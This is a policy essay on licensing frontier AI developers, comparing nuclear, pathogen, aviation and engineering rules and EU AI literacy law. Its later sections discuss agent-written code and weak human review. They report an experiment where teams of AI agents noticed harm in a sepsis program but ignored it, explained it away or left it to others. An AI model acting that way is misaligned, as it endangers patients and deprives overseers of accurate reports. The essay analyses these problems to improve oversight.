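American nuclear law avoids arguments over job titles by licensing activities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses*, anyone who manipulates the controls of a nuclear power plant needs a licence, and "controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is speeding up or slowing down). Anyone who directs the operators needs a senior licence, while the people who designed the reactor need neither licence.

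The equivalent for a frontier model would be a list of actions: starting or altering a training run above the threshold, changing what the model gets rewarded for, editing or switching off its monitoring, and approving its use inside or outside the company. This list would cover an executive who cuts testing short, because approving the release would require a license. It would not cover evaluators, who perform none of these actions, so a sensible rule would add anyone whose test results determine whether a model is approved.

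Newcomers would need a way to gain experience before they are licensed. Reactor trainees may work the controls without a licence if a licensed operator directs them and is present, and new pretraining engineers could learn the same way.

The rules for dangerous pathogens regulate access instead. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that nobody in the United States may have access to a listed pathogen or toxin until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has checked their records and the programme has approved them. Being able to get hold of the material counts as access, so the rule can cover cleaners, IT staff and repair contractors. A laboratory can admit an unapproved person if an approved one escorts them the whole time. For the most dangerous agents, guidance from the CDC, the American public health agency, adds that the employer must assess a person's suitability before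 granting access and keep assessing it afterwards.

The FBI check covers things like convictions, terrorist links and work for a foreign power, but not whether someone can handle anthrax safely. The laboratory has a separate duty to train people. Frontier developers could also separate security checks from competence requirements. Suppose a company has 300 people who can change a model or approve its release, and another 500, including system administrators and data-centre contractors, who could copy its weights. The 300 would need a competence licence and a security check, while the 500 would need only the check and some basic training. Making all 800 sit an examination on reward design would waste a lot of time and give the company a good reason to lobby against the whole scheme.

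### Who examines, and how often

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both American reactors and their operators. The employer puts the candidate forward and certifies that it has trained and needs them. The candidate must pass a medical examination and have already made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant itself or on a simulator that copies it. The written examination draws on 14 subjects, including reactor theory and emergency procedures, and on seven more for the senior licence. Examiners base the questions partly on an analysis of what operators do at that plant and partly on reports of past incidents. In the operating test, candidates must interpret alarms, respond to emergencies and work as part of a control-room team.

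A nuclear plant may write its operators' licensing examinations itself, subject to approval by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and mark the written paper. But when the NRC (1998) adopted this arrangement, it continued to conduct and grade the simulator and walk-through tests, which best show whether someone can do the work. The same division of labour could be used for frontier AI. Companies know the current methods, so they could draft the questions, easing the shortage of outside question-writers, while a government examiner ran the practical test. The government would still need some examiners good enough to spot questions that a company had made too easy.

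The nuclear rules also handle resits sensibly. A candidate can reapply two months after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after each later one. Each time, the employer has to describe the extra training the candidate has received.

Renewing a nuclear reactor operator's licence is much more demanding than collecting credits from webinars. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to retrain continuously, with a comprehensive written examination in each cycle of up to two years and an operating test every year. They must practise some emergencies annually, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years. Rehearsing serious emergencies that few operators will ever face corrects a weakness of job-task analysis, which gives rare emergencies too few examination questions. Staff at frontier AI developers could likewise rehearse a theft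 of model weights each year, or an alarming test result on the evening before a launch.

Nuclear reactor operators who work fewer than seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. A similar rule would be useful for research managers who still approve training runs but haven't worked on one for three years.

The simulator is the hardest part of reactor operator licensing to copy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires it to respond as the real plant would, including in accidents. Engineers can build one because they can calculate how a reactor will behave in an accident it has never had. An AI company could build a practice copy of its training system, run an older model in it and hide some faults for candidates to find. That would be a good test of whether candidates notice a falsified log, but a much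 weaker test of whether they could handle a system more capable than any the examiners had seen, because nobody can calculate how that system would behave.

Another feature of nuclear licensing, tying the licence to an employer, would be harmful in AI. A reactor operator's licence covers only the plant named on it and expires when the holder leaves that employer, or after six years at most. Limiting a licence to one plant makes technical sense because plants differ, and the NRC can waive the examination for someone with recent experience at a comparable plant. But under the same rule, an AI engineer who refused to approve an unsafe training run could lose the job and the licence at once. The main argument for a profession is that its members can say no to an employer, and this rule would make that harder.

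Aviation has a better arrangement, in which the licence belongs to the pilot. An American pilot's licence, officially a certificate, requires a knowledge test and a flight test, and the captain of a jet or other large aircraft also needs a type rating for that model. Airline pilots go through regular checks, often in a simulator. Pilots who change airlines keep their licence and qualifications, and the new employer trains them on its own aircraft and procedures. An AI engineer could likewise hold a general licence on the parts of the syllabus that change slowly and add a qualification for each company's systems. The company could withdraw its own qualification but not the licence.

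### The register and the penalties

A register can follow people between employers, as it does for pathogen workers. Each person has a permanent identifying number, which a new laboratory adds to its own registration. A clearance lasts at most three years (older CDC guidance allowed five), and the government can cancel it at any time. A laboratory that ends somebody's access must tell the programme immediately and give the reason.

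A duty to report when and why evaluators lose their access would be valuable in AI. If a company reported that four evaluators had lost their access in the month before a launch, the regulator would know to contact them. If the company gave a misleading reason, the evaluators could contradict it.

The programme also shows that a government can run such a register. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that in 2024 it covered 230 organisations and 8,902 people with active clearances, refused access to 18 people and carried out 196 inspections. There are far fewer than 230 frontier developers, and they may well have fewer than 8,902 staff in covered roles.

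Most professional registers are public so that clients can check whom they are hiring. But a public list of everyone with access to a frontier model's weights would mainly help spies. The public could instead look up whether a named person holds a licence, while only the regulator could see where that person works and what they can access.

Penalties for individuals are fairly easy to design. The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence for a false statement on the application, for breaking the rules, or for conduct that endangers safe operation. Courts can impose civil penalties, and deliberate violations can be crimes. An AI regulator could adopt nearly all of this system, though it should hold people responsible only for what they controlled. If a manager puts an unlicensed colleague in charge of a training run, the manager and the company have broken the rule, but a licensed engineer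 who works nearby has not.

Anyone who loses a licence needs a quick appeal. Pathogen workers have 180 days to appeal against a refusal or revocation, but they remain barred in the meantime. Barring them is reasonable when they have suspected terrorist links, but months without work would be a serious punishment for an engineer who says the company reported them in revenge, even if they won the appeal.

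Companies are harder to punish. A fine of $100,000 for each unlicensed person would cost a company with six of them $600,000, which is a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Stopping a training run until a licensed person took over would hurt much more, because the chips would sit idle. But regulators seldom use their strongest penalties. In 2024 the pathogen programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and two organisations were on corrective action plans. Officials may have had no need to go further, but an AI regulator whose only serious penalty was closing one of the country's most valuable companies would probably never impose it. It would also need milder penalties, such as a pause for one project or a fine that grew each day.

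Notes to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, record concerns that government departments' differing rules and inspections for pathogens had made compliance so costly and complex that it could discourage legitimate research. The patchwork of state certifications that Hadley feared could discourage legitimate frontier AI research in the same way.

### Europe's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, is the closest thing to a training requirement in current AI law. Its original wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required companies that supply or use AI systems to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating the systems for them. Literacy here means enough skill and understanding to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks.

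The European Union's AI literacy duty set a low standard from the start. In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, the European Commission told companies that they did not need certificates or have to measure what their staff knew, and that an internal record of training was enough. People with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as literate already, although the company should consider whether they also knew about the legal and ethical side. A frontier developer would therefore have needed to do little or nothing to bring its pretraining team up to the standard. The duty makes more sense for the other people the Commission discussed, such as staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT and should know that it can invent facts.

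The consequences for a company that ignored the duty were also unclear. Cabral (2025) pointed out on the EU Law Analysis blog that the Act's list of fines left out Article 4. The Commission answered that national authorities could impose penalties under national law from August 2026.

Legislators weakened the duty a few days before that date. The Commission had first proposed removing it from companies altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under an earlier text published by the Council of the European Union, governments would only have encouraged companies to train people. The European Parliament wanted companies to keep a duty and passed its amendments by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The compromise is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since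 27 July. Under it, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that they enforce the rules on AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office enforces those on general-purpose models. The 2026 regulation also gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of some AI systems, so it might handle a case about a frontier company's own products.

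According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, Article 4 doesn't require standardised training, outside certification or regular checks by the authorities. The guidance recommends keeping records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if somebody came to harm. This suggests that the authorities would mostly look at the training after an accident.

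A stricter rule requires companies that use high-risk AI, for example in recruitment, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). This rule does not cover the people who build the systems, and the 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

Opponents of licensing could reasonably point out that legislators softened even a duty that had no examination or pass mark, less than 18 months after it took effect. Their stated reason was the burden on companies, particularly small ones, which hardly applies to a handful of very rich frontier developers. A duty that binds nearly every business in Europe was always going to be vague, but a separate rule for frontier developers could be far more demanding without affecting other businesses.

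### What an audit would find

Suppose that a frontier developer has 300 people in covered roles, and that an auditor picks 50 at random and asks for their licences. If six of the 300 have no licence, the chance that all six escape the sample is

250/300 × 249/299 × 248/298 × 247/297 × 246/296 × 245/295 ≈ 0.33.

If a company has 300 developers who need a licence and six don't have one, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the six. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would need to check 117 people. If 30 people have no licence, a sample of 50 has over a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 50 is therefore good for catching a company that ignores the rule, but much less reliable for catching one that makes a few exceptions for star researchers.

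The fine has to account for the chance that a violation goes undetected. If the company saves $6 million by filling those six posts with unlicensed people and expects a 67% chance that an audit will catch it, the fine must exceed $6 million ÷ 0.67, or about $9 million, to deter the company.

With an electronic register, an auditor would have little reason to sample, because they could check all 300 names in an afternoon. The main difficulty is that the list may be incomplete. If the company left 20 contractors off it, checking every listed name would not reveal the omission. The auditor should therefore start with the company's computer logs, find out who actually changed the training code or opened the weights, and look up those names in the register. Pathogen laboratories already keep the records this kind of check needs, since they must log the name of everyone who enters a controlled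 area, including escorts, with the date and time.

Even a perfect result would prove only that the papers exist. To learn whether people are competent, the auditor would have to test them again. Suppose the auditor uses the invented examination described earlier, which passes 90% of competent people and 30% of the rest. If all 300 staff are competent, about five of a sample of 50 will fail. If 60 of the 300 are not competent, the sample will contain about ten of them, and about 11 people will fail: seven who are not competent and four who are. The auditor can usually tell these two companies apart, but can't tell which four of the 11 deserved to pass. A bad result would justify investigating the company, but it would be unfair to take away anyone's licence because of it.

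Watching people work would be more informative. The nuclear rules require supervisors or training staff to observe operators systematically, including in simulated emergencies. A regulator could also plant false test results at frontier developers, as researchers would in the proposed trial of safety training, and count how many staff reported them.

### Ways round the rule

Changing job titles is the easiest way to evade a requirement, but a rule based on actions and access mostly prevents this, because a person relabeled a "technical consultant" still appears in the logs. Contractors are no harder to cover if the law applies to anyone who does the work. Even Europe's weak AI literacy duty extends to people outside a company who operate its AI systems on its behalf.

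Moving development abroad is a more serious problem. A company could train its models in a country with no licence and sell them everywhere else. The EU addresses this by regulating access to its market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are established. A licensing law could similarly refuse to admit a model unless qualified people had trained it. This would give a large market power over foreign companies, but only over models that somebody wants to sell there. It would not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own use abroad, and the dangerous part of development might be over before a regulator refused a model.

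Remote work also complicates enforcement, because an unlicensed engineer in another country could log in and alter a training run in a data centre in Texas. The law should therefore apply if either the engineer or the computers are in its territory, and the company should have to block unlicensed people from the controls, wherever they are.

Research exemptions are another way to avoid the requirement. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* notes that the AI Act exempts some research, which could leave the same gap as Sharma's research exemption. Pathogen law has a similar weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that the Select Agent Program covers only certain agents and toxins, and that federal policies generally don't cover privately funded research outside the program. A private laboratory working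 on a dangerous but unlisted agent therefore faces much less oversight, as would a company training a model just under the threshold.

Thousands of open-source volunteers may have written code that ends up in a frontier training run, but they are a smaller problem than they look because few of them can start the run. The licence could fall on the employee who brings the code into the company's system and answers for it. But when a model's weights are published, anyone who downloads them can train the model further at home, and no register of developers can cover them all. For a qualified person to consider the danger, the law has to require that person's approval before publication.

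A requirement is hardest to enforce against governments. Federal agencies make up 13% of the organisations registered with the pathogen programme, and other levels of government make up 29%, so a state can apply personal clearances to its own scientists. But a military AGI project would probably be secret, and its sponsors would be tempted to exempt it. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even a government willing to license its own military engineers could not check whether a rival had done the same. An inspector with security clearance could still verify the licences of engineers on a secret project, which would protect the public from careless work but not from a government that had decided to take the risk.

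### Licences across borders

Frontier developers recruit worldwide, so countries that required a licence would come under pressure to accept one another's licences. Engineering already has a partial arrangement of this kind. Under the Washington Accord of 1989, the bodies that accredit engineering degrees in member countries treat one another's accredited degrees as substantially equivalent, though graduates must still meet local requirements before they can practise. Aviation has a stronger rule for visiting crews. Under the Chicago Convention, a country must accept the licences of a foreign airline's pilots if the state where the aircraft is registered applies at least the agreed minimum standards, but this doesn't entitle those pilots to work for a domestic airline.

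Countries could easily recognise one another's general licences for AGI developers, since technical topics such as sampling error are the same everywhere. Each country could then add a short exam on its own law.

Recognising one another's licences would give countries a new kind of cheating to prevent. Suppose three countries do this, and someone who isn't competent has a 30% chance of passing each country's examination. If they sit all three, they have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7^3) of getting a licence that is valid in every one. The countries would need to share records of failed attempts as well as licences, and count a failure in one towards the waiting period in the others. A country could also attract companies by setting an easy examination, so the countries would need a common minimum standard and the right to inspect one another's examiners.

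Security checks are hard to carry out across borders. A person must be physically in the United States, with a valid visa, to go through the pathogen programme's check, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. An American company with a team in London would need British officials to vet that team and American officials to trust the result, which is plausible between close allies. The United States and China might agree on what a developer should know about evaluations, but neither is likely to let the other decide who can be trusted with model weights.

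## Who is the developer when AI writes the code

Licences, examinations and oaths apply to individuals, so they assume that people do the work. At some frontier developers, AI agents now write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while engineers direct and review them. These requirements would still cover the engineers, but it is less clear what the engineers would be vouching for.

### How much of the work AI does

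Anthropic told US securities regulators that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Daily code volume per engineer that quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or state how much code is used without human edits.

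Writing code is only part of building a model, and Anthropic estimates Claude's role in the rest separately. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in The Business Times, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, on a scale developed by the non-profit Epoch AI. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously.

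By April 2026, AI generated 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then reviewed (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer them or contribute. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains to AI helping to build its successors, and said Google would keep human oversight of the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

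These numbers conflict less than they seem to. If Claude writes a change to an engineer's instructions, Anthropic counts it as AI-written, while Google DeepMind would count it as steered by a person. Thubron notes in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that some companies count new code, while others count shipped code or AI-assisted work. A licensing board would need to know what share of changes a person understood before they took effect, a figure no company appears to publish.

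### What an engineer's seal means

Engineering has long had a rule for people who answer for work that others did. Before sealing and signing a document, a licensed engineer must have been in responsible charge of the work. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), a template for state boards, set four conditions that the engineer must meet and document. The client must make the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. The engineer must supervise the preparation and contribute to it before it is finished, review the final version, and have and use the authority to make any necessary changes. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* states that reviewing documents after others have prepared them doesn't count as responsible charge.

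Several engineers can seal one project if a note shows what each is responsible for. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers the public, the engineer must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The developer with the discriminatory hiring tool had no such duty to cite.

Engineering boards have mostly treated AI as another tool. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) concluded that the existing rules were adequate. Engineers may use AI on projects they are already competent to do, but they must review the output and take responsibility for whatever they seal. NCEES's *Policy Manual* (2025) adds that engineers should check the results independently and document the methods, data and assumptions behind them.

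North Carolina's engineering board is stricter. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to oversee all the data that goes into the AI and to be able to reproduce its output without any AI program.

NSPE's ethics case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* shows what counts as too little review. An environmental engineer whose mentor had retired used AI tools to draft a report on a contaminant and design plans for the same site. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. NSPE's ethics board found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans. It accepted how the engineer had checked the report,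 but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out citations.

The board compared AI to an engineering intern, whose suggestions an engineer should question and understand before accepting. The comparison works for one engineer with one drafting tool. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August and 5,300 employees at the end of September, or more than five agents per employee, even counting employees who never work with a model.

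Interns also usually know less than their supervisors, which may not be true of AI agents. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If that continues, a supervisor who overrules an agent may often make the work worse.

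In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), who runs Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. She answers that under state law only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility. That establishes who is to blame if a design fails, but not whether the review was adequate.

### Six signatures on one training run

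Suppose six licensed people direct a ten-week training run and 2,000 agents carry it out. Each of the six signs for part of the work.

| Stage | Who signs | What they would have to review | Where the review becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Run director | Purpose, size and reasons to stop the run | Agents propose the plan and the director only approves it |
| Data and code | Engineering lead | Data sources and changes to the training code | Agents make more changes than anyone can read |
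| Rewards | Post-training lead | What earns a reward, with examples | Agents write the tasks and also grade the answers |
| Monitoring | Security lead | Alerts and changes to the monitors | Agents decide which alerts to pass on |
| Tests | Evaluation lead | Test design and the failed runs | The lead reads only an agent's summary |
| Release | Executive | The safety case and any dissent | The executive checks only that the other five signed |

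The shortage of review time is worst for code. If the agents make 40,000 changes and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours. The engineering lead, working 50 hours a week, has 500 hours over ten weeks, enough to review one change in 20 while doing nothing else. If ten of the changes were dangerous, a random sample of that size would have only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of including any of them.

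The lead could instead read every change that affects rewards or monitoring. If there were 400, this would take 100 hours, which is manageable. But someone has to sort the changes first, and if agents do it, the lead sees only what they select. The company could also hire 19 more reviewers. A frontier developer could easily pay them, but waiting for their reviews would give up much of the speed that made agents attractive.

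The six could meet most of the conditions for responsible charge, since they would be involved from the start and could have the authority to make changes. The requirement to review the final version is harder to meet, because that version is a set of weights that nobody can read as an engineer reads a drawing, so the signatories would have to rely on tests.

They could not meet North Carolina's condition if a board took it literally. At 45 times the 2024 volume, an engineer working at the 2024 pace would need more than 11 years to reproduce three months of code. Volume is a crude measure of effort, and a board might require only that the engineer understood the code well enough to rewrite any part of it, but certifying even that would be risky.

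The engineering lead could more honestly sign a narrower statement, certifying that they had read all 400 sensitive changes and a random 4% of the rest, and listing the faults they found. That reading would fill the 500 hours. The oath that worked best in the tax game also named the exact act.

### How well people review what AI makes

There is little published evidence on how well humans review AI-written code. TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code* reports that Anthropic found an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the issues that human reviewers missed. This shows that automated review helps, but we can't tell how good the human reviewers were without knowing how many issues they caught.

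Reviewers are less likely to read code carefully when there is more of it. If a colleague needed 20 minutes in 2024 to review the code an average engineer contributed in a day, reviewing a day's code with the same care would now take 15 hours.

Anthropic screens every action its agents take on its main internal platform before they carry it out. In August the screen made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. People couldn't do this screening, because at ten seconds a decision it would take over 17,000 of them working full time, more than three times Anthropic's whole staff. About 11 people could review the 21,000 or so blocked actions at five minutes each, but they would never see the harmful actions that the screen let through.

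Teams of agents can also overlook dangers that a single agent would catch. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

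With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a program written by a team of one project manager and eight coders caught a much smaller share of the cases than a single agent's program, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the two weakest. But on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, at three points. Testing a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave.

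The agents in the teams tended to stick to their own parts of the program. They tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others. In the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

The most reliable way to close the gap was for the project manager to write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and the power to change any file. Having the agents review one another's work or telling them to report concerns to the manager did not reliably close it.

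This supports naming someone who answers for the whole system, as responsible charge does. But the safety lead in the experiment was another AI agent, working inside the team at the same speed. A human signatory who waits for agents to report problems more closely resembles the project manager in the failed arrangement, because agents that never test the whole system have nothing to report. A frontier developer might do best with an agent as safety lead and a person who writes the specification and checks the lead's work. The experiment covered only Claude models, on tasks far smaller than a training run, so it gives developers a reason to try this arrangement but doesn't prove that it would work.

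### Fewer people to license, or the wrong ones

Supporters of licensing can take some encouragement from this, because if a few people direct each training run, a board has fewer candidates to examine and each of them matters more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Training should therefore be more useful than it used to be, since an engineer who misunderstands reward design can now pass the mistake on to hundreds of agents in an afternoon.

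NSPE already holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards for licensed engineers. This would cover a director who oversees such a system but never writes any code.

The number of people isn't falling, at least at Anthropic, which had only 940 employees at the end of 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code usually needs as many engineers as before, and perhaps more, according to Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. A licence limited to people who approve the important steps would still cover a small group, but a licence for everyone who directs agents might cover more people every year.

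Opponents can reply that the licensing exam would test the wrong party. As agents lead more of the research, the signatories will increasingly approve plans they didn't conceive, which NSPE's definition of responsible charge rules out. A malpractice suit could still make someone pay, but that person may have had no realistic chance of preventing the harm. Examining the agents instead would mean testing a model, which is a job for the regulator of companies and models. The result would also go out of date quickly, since Google alone released four new versions of Gemini within a few months.

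Agents also weaken the best argument for a profession, that its members could refuse unsafe work. In the invented example, refusing was worthwhile only if the company had less than a 90% chance of finding a replacement. A company that can give the job to an agent is almost certain to get it done, unless the agent refuses too. A licence just to write training code would therefore no longer achieve much. The law could restore the engineer's power by requiring a licensed person's signature before a training run starts or a model goes into use, because an agent couldn't supply one.

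For now the supporters have the stronger argument, because people still steer most of the work, but that could change within a year or two. A regulator could check whether it has by planting faults in agent-written code and counting how many the signatories catch. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', and evaluators with that access could run the test. If a signatory caught only four of 20 planted faults, the regulator could limit how many agents that person may answer for, or stop accepting their signature.
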